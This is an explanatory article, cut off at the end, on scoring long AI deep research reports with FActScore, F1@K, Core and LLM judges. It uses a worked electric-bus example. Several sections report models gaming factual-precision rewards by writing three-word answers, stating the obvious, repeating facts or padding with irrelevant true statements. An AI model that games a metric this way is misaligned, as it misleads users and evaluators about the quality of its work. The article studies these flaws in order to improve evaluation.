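# Evaluating the long reports of deep research systems: factual precision, coverage and what they leave out

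## Why a long report is harder to score than search results or a short answer

A deep research system is an AI system that plans, searches and reads many sources over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Alibaba (under the name Qwen) all offer one, and people use them for questions that would otherwise take hours of reading. Comparing two such systems, or training a better one, requires a way to score their reports. This has turned out to be much harder than scoring a search engine or a quiz answer.

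### What the systems do and what they write

A deep research system is built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that powers chatbots. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four parts. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches the web or other collections and filters the results, keeps and revises notes on its findings, and writes the answer. It can repeat these steps many times. Conventional retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the older way to connect a language model to documents, follows a fixed procedure of fetching passages from a ready-made index and then writing from them.

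*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system built for legal, tax and news research. A planner splits the question into topics, typically three to five. A separate researcher program works on each topic with a limited number of searches and has no access to the other topics or the other researchers' findings. The planner then reviews all the findings and either orders another round to fill gaps or stops. Finally, a reporter, which cannot search, writes the text with a citation for every claim. A topic that the planner misses in every round will therefore probably be missing from the report.

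Not every question needs a long report. *ReportLogic* (2026) selects only test questions that require several outside sources and suit an answer with multiple sections. This excludes requests for a definition, but a question such as "Should a city replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones?" would qualify.

The reports vary a good deal in size. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to four commercial systems, whose reports averaged from about 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Perplexity to about 9,230 for Google's Gemini. Depending on the system, the average report contained 25 to 117 claim–source pairs, each made up of one claim and one source it cites.

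### Scoring search results and short answers

The standard way to score a search engine starts with people, who read documents and label each one as relevant or not relevant to a question. Two fractions follow from the labels:

- precision = relevant documents returned ÷ all documents returned
- recall = relevant documents returned ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

If a collection holds 20 relevant documents and the engine returns ten, eight of them relevant, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, here 0.53. Order also matters, because people read from the top. A common measure of ranking, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), gives each relevant document less credit the further down the list it appears, usually by dividing its credit by log₂(rank + 1). The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order.

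Relevance labels take a lot of work to produce, and recall can only be measured on a closed collection, because nobody knows how many relevant pages the open web holds. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses only BrowseComp-Plus, on the grounds that it is the only public benchmark of its kind with relevance labels for each question. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions, a fixed set of documents and two sets of labels. One set marks documents on the topic, and the other, stricter set marks documents from which a reader could derive the answer. But once such labels exist, scoring search results takes only arithmetic, and the same labels can be used for any number of search engines.

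Short answers are easier still to score. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the original BrowseComp as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. A Korean counterpart, *K-BrowseComp* (2026), includes only questions with exactly one answer, which must not change over time. The grader is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese version, takes its grading prompt from the original BrowseComp. Under this prompt, the judge receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and decides whether the response's final answer matches. It must not attempt the problem or argue for a different answer, so it needs no knowledge of the subject.

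In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of task deep search and reserve "deep research" for combining many sources into an analytical report. Being good at deep search does not guarantee being good at deep research. *MiroEval* (2026) points out that deep search benchmarks measure retrieval or short-answer correctness, not the quality of a long text.

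### Relevant sources can still be incomplete

Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, argue against scoring a system's sources with the usual retrieval measures and assuming that good sources make a good report. If a search on the city's question returns just ten articles about the price of electric buses, all ten are relevant, and the search has perfect precision and a perfect ranking. Yet a writer who works from them has no information about range in winter. The measures don't detect this gap because people label the relevance of each document separately, while completeness depends on the whole set.

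An alternative, CRUX, directly measures the content of a set of retrieved passages. It starts from human-written summaries of several news articles. From each summary, an LLM produces an open-ended question and a list of sub-questions that the summary answers. An LLM then grades how well each passage answers each sub-question on a scale from 0 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counts as an answer. Coverage is the share of sub-questions that at least one passage answers. The same procedure measures the coverage of a text that a model writes from those passages.

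Ju and colleagues drew 48 sets of ten passages from the results of three search methods and had a model write a text from each set. They then checked how well each retrieval measure predicted which texts would cover the most, using Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). The passages' own coverage had a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for recall and 0.56 for both nDCG and MAP, a similar ranking measure.

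The gap is modest, and part of it arises because the same sub-questions are used to score both the passages and the final text. It also depends on the set-up. In a further comparison on the same news collection, with 20 passages per set, plain coverage reached only 0.60, compared with 0.66 for recall and 0.70 for nDCG. The experiment therefore does not show that ranking measures are useless as predictors. Regardless of the experiment, though, counting relevant documents cannot show that they all repeat one another.

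The study's second result matters more for reports. Even when Ju and colleagues gave the model passages that together answered every sub-question, its texts covered only 62 to 65 percent of the sub-questions. The model was small by current standards, and a better one would presumably omit less. But a model can still leave out material that its sources contain, so evaluators have to score the report itself.

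### Where a report resists scoring

Two competent analysts would write quite different reports on the bus question. One might open with the budget and the other with air quality, and both might be excellent, so there is no single reference text to match. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) showed that matching works badly even for paragraph-length answers. The standard measure at the time, ROUGE-L, rewards an answer for sharing long sequences of words, in order, with a reference answer. In one of the paper's examples, on shielding electronics, an answer picked at random from unrelated questions scored 19.4, while a real human answer scored 18.6. The paper's own system beat the human answers on ROUGE-L overall, although human raters preferred the human answers about four times as often. A report of several thousand words can be good in far more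 ways than a paragraph can. It can also be good in one respect and poor in another, which is why *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) concludes that long reports rarely allow a single reliable check.

A long report is also harder to score because a report with a hundred claims nearly always contains both true and false ones, while a short answer is right or wrong. In a test of four commercial systems by Fan and colleagues, an LLM judge found that the cited source fully supported the claim in 55 to 71 percent of claim-source pairs, depending on the system, though an unsupported claim may still be true. A single verdict on the whole text would be nearly meaningless, so it makes sense to split the report into small statements and check each one. FActScore, the best-known method of this type, gives the share of facts that a source supports. But *When Does an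 Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) observes that a single rate of factual correctness is not enough to evaluate a long report. Such a rate normally counts every fact equally, so an error in the year a bus manufacturer was founded lowers the score as much as an error in the price of its buses.

Checking the statements in a report also doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. A bus report that never mentions winter can still read smoothly. An omission "leaves no text to point at", as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by one error, and tested whether an LLM judge with access to the transcript would score the note with the error lower. Eight judge designs did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50 to 63 percent of the time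 when it was an omission. Guessing at random would give 50 percent.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had found the same asymmetry in *AbsenceBench*, with older models and a task that looks trivial because the model was given both the original and the shortened document. In the medical study, it partly helped to list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note. Key point recall, the share of needed points that a report contains, is based on a similar idea. But a research question has no transcript, so somebody must first decide which points belong on the list.

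Citations are also hard to score, because a claim may depend on several sources together. The claim that electric buses cost more to buy but less to run may rest on a price list and an operator's accounts, neither of which supports it alone. Fan and colleagues' method tests a claim against each cited source separately, so a sound claim of this kind cannot get full marks. Citing the wrong source for a claim is also a different error from inventing the claim. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by searching everything the system retrieved, not only the page it cites. On 100 questions chosen because they provoke errors, six systems invented 10 to 15 percent of their claims and attached 7 to 21 percent to the wrong source.

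Sources may also contradict each other. Yu and colleagues list a failure in which the system overlooks the conflict and relies on whichever source it encountered early or often. Every sentence of the report can then have a supporting citation even though the report omits the dissenting study. Zhan and colleagues have some evidence that this is a general tendency. Among highly relevant material, the systems ignored 84 percent of the small groups of similar passages and 74 percent of the large ones, so they favored what many passages repeat. A single study that contradicts the others would form one of these small groups.

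An early error can also cause later ones. Suppose a system starts by taking the range of an electric bus from a brochure that assumes mild weather, then uses that figure to work out how many buses the city needs, how many chargers, and the total cost. A checker might count one error or four, or none if it consults the same brochure. Zhan and colleagues traced such chains and found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that set off others fell in the first third of the process. They call this a "domino effect", though their figures suggest it is uncommon, at least in planning. In the five systems whose plans they could observe, between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of planned actions built on earlier false content. When it does happen, it is hard to tell from the final text where the error began.

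Even a report without a single false statement can mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of novels and television episodes into events and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent, and a woman then leaves him and goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her outing appears to provoke the violence. They then measured how often scoring methods rated the honest version above the misleading one. FActScore did so 50 percent of the time, which is chance. The best existing method they tried, a language model that read the whole text at once, reached 64 percent. Their own method, which also checks the order of events, did better than the existing ones that check a text piece by piece. These were stories and small models, so the exact figures may not carry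 over to research reports. But a method that checks facts separately will still ignore the connections between them, and a report's recommendations depend mostly on those connections.

The answer key for a long report can go out of date. K-BrowseComp can be limited to questions whose answers don't change, but people ask deep research systems about battery prices, court rulings and drug trials, where the answers do change. Chen and colleagues note that a document can be valid in itself and still be the wrong basis for an answer, for instance when new evidence has overturned a medical guideline. Readers can't tell this from the document alone, so a fluent report with accurate citations can be wrong. Graders who use a list of correct points that experts drew up last year can also penalize a report for being up to date.

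The obvious remedy is to have experts read the reports, but this is slow. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to choose between two answers and explain their choice. The experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, even though the answers averaged a few hundred words at most. A Gemini report is roughly twenty times as long. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts giving different weight to qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding, rather than to careless reading.

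LLM judges do most of the grading, mainly because of cost. A judge has no correct answer to compare a long report with, and grading is far harder than in BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues adjusted their judge's prompts until its scores came close to those of three experts on 120 reports, but its quality scores on those reports still differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The four commercial systems in their comparison were all within 0.61 points of each other in overall quality. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random error in such a comparison, but not a judge's consistent bias toward one system's style.

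### Three reports on the buses

To see what a given score measures, suppose three systems each write a report on whether a city should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones. A good report needs five key points, meaning information that the city needs and the source documents contain: purchase cost, running cost, range in cold weather, depot charging and lifetime emissions.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
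|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Facts that the sources support | 10 | 36 | 36 |
| Key points in the report | purchase cost, lifetime emissions | all five | all five |
| Recommendation | fits its own figures | fits its own figures | contradicts its own cost figures |

Report A is short and contains no errors, but a city that relied on it would learn nothing about winter range or chargers. Report B has four times as many facts, including four that the sources don't support. Report C is identical to report B except for its recommendation, which is not counted among the checkable facts.

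## FActScore: the share of facts that a source supports

FActScore measures the share of a text's factual statements that a chosen source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *FACTSCORE* for short biographies written by chatbots. Many later methods for checking long texts keep its basic procedure. Researchers have since tried such methods on deep research reports, which differ from biographies in ways that affect the result.

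### From a text to a score

The procedure starts by splitting the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A person or a program then looks up each fact in a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and marks it as supported or not. The score of the text is the supported share, and the score of a system is the average over its texts. In symbols, for a text y with the list of atomic facts A(y), a knowledge source C and a system M:

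- f(y) = (1 ÷ |A(y)|) × Σ 1[C supports a], where the sum runs over every fact a in A(y)
- FActScore(M) = the average of f(y) over all prompts that M answers

The expression 1[C supports a] equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The average excludes refusals, so declining a prompt doesn't lower a system's score. Each text has the same weight, whatever its length. If one text has ten facts, all supported, and another has 40 facts, 20 of them supported, the FActScore is (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, although only 30 of the 50 facts are supported.

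Min and colleagues chose such small units because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. The average ChatGPT sentence in their study contained 4.4 facts, and 40 percent of the sentences contained both kinds. Some earlier methods gave such sentences a "partial support" label, which is hard to apply consistently. Others rejected the whole sentence, so a text with one error in every sentence scored as badly as a text that was entirely wrong.

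FActScore is designed to measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A claim counts as supported if the source repeats it, even if it is false, and a true claim that the source doesn't mention counts as unsupported. The same report on electric buses could therefore score quite differently against manufacturers' brochures than against transit agencies' records.

Splitting a text into facts can make one mistake count several times. The prompt for the language model that does the splitting includes an example in which a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight facts. Five of them give his birth date and describe him as retired, American, an astronaut and a test pilot. The other three say that he was Command Module Pilot, that he had this role for Apollo 11, and that he had it for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had held a different role, all three would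 be wrong, whereas a wrong birth date would affect only one fact. Human annotators were told to judge only what each fact adds to the others, which avoids this repeated counting, but the automatic version has no such rule.

A program may also split the same text into different claims each time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims. Two runs gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the texts.

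### The human study

Min and colleagues first checked facts by hand. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from five levels of fame and four world regions, and prompted InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to write a biography of each. Only PerplexityAI could search the web. InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, and annotators corrected the splits. A second group, made up of freelance fact-checkers, then labeled each fact using English Wikipedia.

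This cost about $4 per text, for texts averaging 110 to 155 words. At the same rate, checking one Gemini report of the length Fan and colleagues measured would cost roughly $200, and probably more, since Wikipedia alone would rarely be enough to check its claims.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per text | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
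| FActScore | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Score if refusals count as zero | 42.3 | 50.0 | 64.9 |

The systems and their scores are long out of date, but the last row still shows how much a system can gain when refusals are excluded. ChatGPT refused about one prompt in seven, and its lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 16 points to 8 if those refusals count as failures.

All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 for the most famous people to 16 for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could look people up. Facts near the end of a biography were also correct less often than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because the things a biography mentions first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training data, and because early errors lead to later ones.

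PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate which sentences were accurate. It cited sources for 36.0 percent of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6 percent of the unsupported sentences.

The annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that don't belong in the biography. When the prompt was about John Estes, for example, one text described the actor William Estes instead. Irrelevant facts count as failures in the final score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them from relevant but unsupported facts. PerplexityAI had more irrelevant facts (14.8 percent) than relevant but unsupported ones (11.1 percent), because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85 rather than 71.5.

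### The automatic estimator and its "error rate"

Annotation costs $4 per text, so Min and colleagues built an estimator that replaces the annotators with language models. InstructGPT splits the text into facts. For each fact, a search program fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A second model, the evaluator, then uses the passages to label the fact "True" or "False".

The FActScore paper tests several evaluators and recommends two, ChatGPT and LLAMA+NP. LLAMA+NP combines a small open model with a test of word probabilities. For this test, a program hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates from Wikipedia's text how likely that word is. A fact passes only if the model and the probability test both accept it.

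The paper's abstract reports an error rate of less than 2 percent for the estimator. Here "error rate" means the gap between two averages, the FActScore from human labels and the estimated FActScore. The share of wrong verdicts can be higher, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a text has ten facts and people find support for six. If the estimator wrongly rejects two of those six and wrongly accepts two of the other four, it also arrives at six out of ten, so the error rate is zero even though four of the ten verdicts are wrong.

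An evaluator can have a low error rate without judging individual facts well. The paper's random-guessing baseline gives every system a score of about 50, which happens to be close to the true scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so its error rates for them are only 7.5 and 8.3 points. The small open model with the Wikipedia passages but without the probability test was much better at telling which facts lacked support, yet its error rates were higher, at 14.1 and 17.1 points.

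The same thing happens with the two recommended evaluators. The table compares their error rates with their F1 scores for finding unsupported facts. F1 combines the share of rejected facts that lack support with the share of unsupported facts that the evaluator rejects.

| Biographies by | Error rate, ChatGPT | Error rate, LLAMA+NP | F1, ChatGPT | F1, LLAMA+NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 5.1 | 1.4 | 87.5 | 83.2 |
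| ChatGPT | 6.8 | 0.4 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 0.8 | 9.9 | 65.8 | 53.3 |

ChatGPT judges individual facts better than LLAMA+NP in every row, but it has the higher error rate in two of the three. Most of its mistakes are accepting unsupported facts, which raises the average. LLAMA+NP makes more mistakes on the first two systems' texts, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out.

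Neither evaluator has an error below 2 points on all three systems. The claim in the abstract holds only if one uses LLAMA+NP for the first two systems and ChatGPT for PerplexityAI. Finding out which evaluator suits a new system requires human labels, which the estimator is supposed to make unnecessary. Min and colleagues recommend running both evaluators and reporting how well they agree.

An evaluator whose mistakes cancel out may be good enough for ranking systems, but the F1 scores are the relevant ones for finding and correcting the errors in a single report. They are lowest for PerplexityAI, the only one of the three systems that resembles a deep research system, partly because its output contained fewer unsupported facts to find.

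The evaluator's accuracy also depends on the passages it receives. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT, 70 percent occurred because the passages contained no direct evidence either way. For instance, an evaluator may have to read the entire page to confirm that an actor did not appear in a film.

There is little evidence on how well the estimator works outside biographies. Min and colleagues tried it on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, using a collection of such papers as the source. It gave a score of 73.6, compared with 66.2 from human labels.

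### How the method runs now

The original estimator depends on commercial models, and the first LLAMA is no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it as *OpenFActScore*, which can use any model from the public Hugging Face library to split the text into facts or to check them. They recommend Olmo for splitting and Gemma for checking. The procedure is otherwise much the same: the checking model gets five Wikipedia passages per fact and a true-or-false question.

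On the facts from the 2023 human study, Gemma scored the three systems at 48.8, 60.0 and 67.3, compared with human scores of 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5. It scored the weakest system too high and the strongest too low, which narrowed the gap between them from 29 points to 18.5. Olmo was good at splitting text into facts but poor at checking them. Its scores were 11 to 25 points too high, though it still ranked the three systems in the right order.

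Lage and Ostermann then used OpenFActScore to rescore old biographies by ten models. It gave GPT-4's biographies 50.1, whereas the original ChatGPT evaluator had given them 73.1 and LLAMA+NP 59.9. Across the ten models, however, the new scores correlated with each set of old ones at more than 0.99. Because the scores themselves differ so much between evaluators, a FActScore of 60 means very little unless one knows which models did the evaluating, and scores from papers with different evaluators aren't comparable.

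Rankings hold up better, but the correlation overstates their reliability. The ten models differed widely in quality, scoring from 17 to 73 under the ChatGPT evaluator, so almost any sensible method would rank them roughly correctly. The order did change when two models were close. ChatGPT scored half a point higher than GPT-4 under LLAMA+NP but lower under the other two evaluators. Commercial deep research systems tend to be close to one another, so their rankings could also change with the evaluator.

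*It's All Training* (2026) uses a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, for both steps of the method and separates facts that the source contradicts from facts on which it is inconclusive. The original FActScore treats the two alike, although a wrong price and a price that the source doesn't mention are different problems for a reader. The study also calculates its margins of error by resampling whole texts rather than single facts. Facts in the same text tend to be right or wrong together, so 500 texts with 20 facts each provide much less information than 10,000 independent facts would.

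FActScore needs to be checked against human labels in each new language. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which applies a modified FActScore to answers from GPT-5, did this for Chinese by translating the original human-labeled facts and their Wikipedia pages. The automatic score was 7.8 percent lower than the human one.

### Three assumptions, applied to a research report

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well. A report on whether a city should buy electric buses fits them much less well.

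FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate, which was only mostly true even for biographies. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96 percent of facts, depending on the system, and about 70 percent of their disagreements concerned facts that were debatable. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but metal detectors had existed for decades when he patented his, so it is debatable whether Wikipedia supports the statement that he was an inventor. A report on electric buses will contain many similar statements, such as "Electric buses have proved themselves in cold climates", where the answer depends on how many cities and winters count as proof.

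*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PhD-level specialists could check claims from real deep research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims among these whose correct labels they already knew, and four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error. The specialists labeled only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI agents.

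The hidden claims therefore had definite answers, and the specialists could recognize most of them when shown the evidence, but they couldn't reliably find that evidence themselves. This is a different problem from debatability, but it affects FActScore in the same way, because the human labels meant to validate an automatic score may be wrong.

The study also tested four automatic checkers that, like FActScore's estimator, compare each claim with short retrieved passages. They judged 52.5 to 58.5 percent of claims correctly, while an agent that searches repeatedly and queries whole documents reached 83.4 percent. Huang and colleagues explain that a single passage rarely supports a claim in a research report, because the evidence is often spread across a document. The short-passage checkers then tend to call the claim unsupported. The comparison may favor the agent, because versions of it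 helped revise the benchmark's labels. But the checkers' results are close to chance, and a report could get a low FActScore because its claims are hard to look up.

FActScore assumes that all facts are equally important. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how this assumption affects the score in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph answering each of 6,733 questions, then produce two damaged versions of each paragraph, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that got it wrong. For the question of which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the false version first names the Sioux instead of the Apache.

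On open-ended questions, the intact paragraphs had an average FActScore of 83.62. Those without the key information scored 83.58, even though the deletion removed about nine of their 29 facts on average. The paragraphs with false key information scored 78.84. The formula implies a drop of about five points when one or two facts in 29 become false, so the score works as designed. But a reader who wanted the key information would consider the answer worthless.

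The effect is stronger in a long report because each fact is a smaller share of the total. If a bus report contains 100 facts, a wrong purchase price lowers its score by one percentage point. Background material also splits easily into many facts. A sentence on when and where a manufacturer was founded, by whom and under what name might yield five, while the statement that electric buses cost less over their lifetime yields one.

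FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, but Wikipedia sometimes does. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 23 of 700 random facts from English Wikipedia, or 3.3 percent, contradicted another statement in the encyclopedia. An AI system searched for the contradictions, and the researchers checked its finds by hand. In one example, a table dates the creation of a French duke's title 23 years too early, so a checker that retrieves the table will reject the correct date.

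An inconsistency of a few percent is tolerable for biographies, but sources on the open web can disagree by much more. For example, a manufacturer may give a bus a range of 300 kilometers while an operator records 180 in January. Both figures are easy to find, so the verdict on each depends on which page the search program returns first.

The choice of source affects the score even when sources don't contradict each other. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies by several models against web search results and then each subject's Wikipedia article. The supported share was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia for every model that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that had support on the web. A small check in the original study had suggested a milder problem. Of 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts about obscure people, three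 had support elsewhere on the web.

Min and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that FActScore does not apply to nuanced, open-ended and debatable facts, or to sources that often conflict. By that standard, it suits the parts of a bus report that state prices, dates and battery sizes, but not the parts that assess those facts.

### A perfect score for an incomplete report

Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would contain nothing about what a text leaves out. The three bus reports show the consequence:

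| | Supported facts ÷ all facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | 10 ÷ 10 | 1.0 |
| Report B | 36 ÷ 40 | 0.9 |
| Report C | 36 ÷ 40 | 0.9 |

Report A ranks first although it includes only two of the five key points. Reports B and C tie because they differ only in the recommendation, which does not affect the score.

Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but omits the most important part of the story, which is how she got back into the line of succession. The biography covers her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the succession, and the fact that she was queen from 1553.

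The same gap appears in the paper's comparison of two families of open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Models of the same size from the two families had very similar scores, but Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts each, while those of the smaller Vicuna model averaged 46 and those of the larger one 51. The smallest model in each family scored about 40 percent, which means roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts per biography from Alpaca, and 18 supported and 27 unsupported from Vicuna. The two models score about the same, although some readers would prefer Alpaca's biographies and others Vicuna's.

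A system can even score well on precision by writing almost nothing. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained answered requests for a biography with an average of three words, and it had the highest precision of all the models on that task, 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the model before training. They used VeriScore, which calculates precision the same way as FActScore.

Min and colleagues already addressed this criticism in the 2023 paper. They claimed to measure only precision, left recall to future work, and advised others to report the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score. Some recent work follows this advice at least in part. *It's All Training* gives the fact count beside the score, and *Factuality on Demand* (2026) treats the number of facts as a separate measure of how informative an answer is. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026),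 co-written by one of the original authors, adds a recall score that gives more weight to important facts, whereas the earlier F1@K only compares the number of supported facts with a target.

With the fact counts beside the scores, a reader of the bus table can see that report A is a quarter as long as the others and may suspect that something is missing. The counts don't show what is missing, and the reader can't use them to tell B from C.

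Padding can also produce a high score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model with a reward for factual precision alone, and the model began to add true but less relevant statements. Its answers won 43.5 percent of comparisons with those of the untrained model, against 54.4 percent when the reward also covered relevance. Amatya and colleagues repeated this kind of training, at first without rewarding relevance. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. This answer received a factual accuracy reward of 0.93 out of a possible 1.

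## Repairs to fact-level precision, and its use on cited reports

A system can raise its FActScore, the share of a text's facts that a source supports, by writing very little, repeating itself or stating the obvious. A text can also score perfectly if each of its facts is true but together they mislead. Researchers have addressed these faults one at a time, mostly with biographies and short answers. Others have adapted the method to deep research reports, where they usually check each claim against the web page the report cites for it.

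### A target number of facts

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) dealt with the problem of short answers in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks each fact against web search results instead of Wikipedia pages. Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a target number of supported facts, K. For a text with S supported and N unsupported facts:

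- precision = S ÷ (S + N)
- recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K), or 0 if S is 0

The three bus reports then score as follows:

| | Supported facts | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Report B | 36 of 40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Report C | 36 of 40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

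With a target K of 20 facts, report B scores far higher than report A, which is the order a city would want. With a target of 10, report A comes first, as it did under FActScore. The order switches between 11 and 12, so the ranking depends on the choice of K. No value is right for every question, because one may need 30 facts and another 300. The count also depends on the program that splits the text, since one that splits sentences more finely will find more facts in the same report and bring it closer to the target.

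This quantity is "recall" only in a loose sense, since K is a number and not a list of facts that the report should contain. If report A gained ten true facts about the history of a bus manufacturer, it would have 20 supported facts out of 20 and an F1@20 of 1.0, higher than report B's, while still covering only two of the five key points.

### Repetition and obvious facts

The extra facts don't even have to be new. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden stating ten times that he is human gets a perfect FActScore.

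To see how easily a model could learn such tricks, they wrote two kinds of bad biography for five people. One kind contained only vague or obvious statements, and the other repeated easy facts and listed several alternatives where the truth was uncertain. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write more biographies in both styles, then trained copies of Mistral and of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write that way by default.

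| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

When GPT-2 stated the obvious, it scored 28 points higher than the normal version of Mistral. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

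Core, the method in the right-hand column, adds a step between splitting the text and checking the facts. It starts with a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A model estimates how probable each fact in the text is, given those statements, and the fact's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A fact that anyone could guess therefore has a weight near zero, and a specific one has a large weight. The program then selects the set of facts with the largest total weight, subject to two conditions:

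- no selected fact may follow from another selected fact
- at least a set share of the selected facts must follow from the sentences they came from, because programs that split texts sometimes add things

Only the selected facts go to the checker. This also reduces the repeated counting in the Michael Collins example, where a single wrong role made three facts wrong. The statement that he was Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 implies the two shorter ones, so Core would keep only one of the three. The selection also stops a text from earning partial credit by naming every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed on both heads and tails, counting the two outcomes separately gives it half marks. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the text scores zero.

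In a further test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported facts in good biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core.

The repair can also lower the scores of good answers. Normal Mistral answers to medical questions scored 83.4 under SAFE and 71.3 when Core selected the facts first, so scores with and without Core are not comparable. Core also measures how surprising a fact is rather than how useful it is. The year a bus manufacturer was founded is hard to guess, so it would have a large weight even though it doesn't help the city decide. Core's optional filter drops facts from irrelevant sentences, but among the facts that remain, the checker still gives the founding year and the purchase price equal credit.

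Padding can also inflate scores from methods that don't split a text into facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six ways of checking a summary against its source document. Adding sentences without content raised the scores from several of them, often by more than the difference between a less factual model and a more factual one. Appending a random sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary also raised its score from most of the methods, even though the errors remained. A GPT-4o-mini judge that scored each summary directly was robust to both changes. The summaries covered news, dialogues and similar texts, and were much shorter than research reports.

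### True facts about two people

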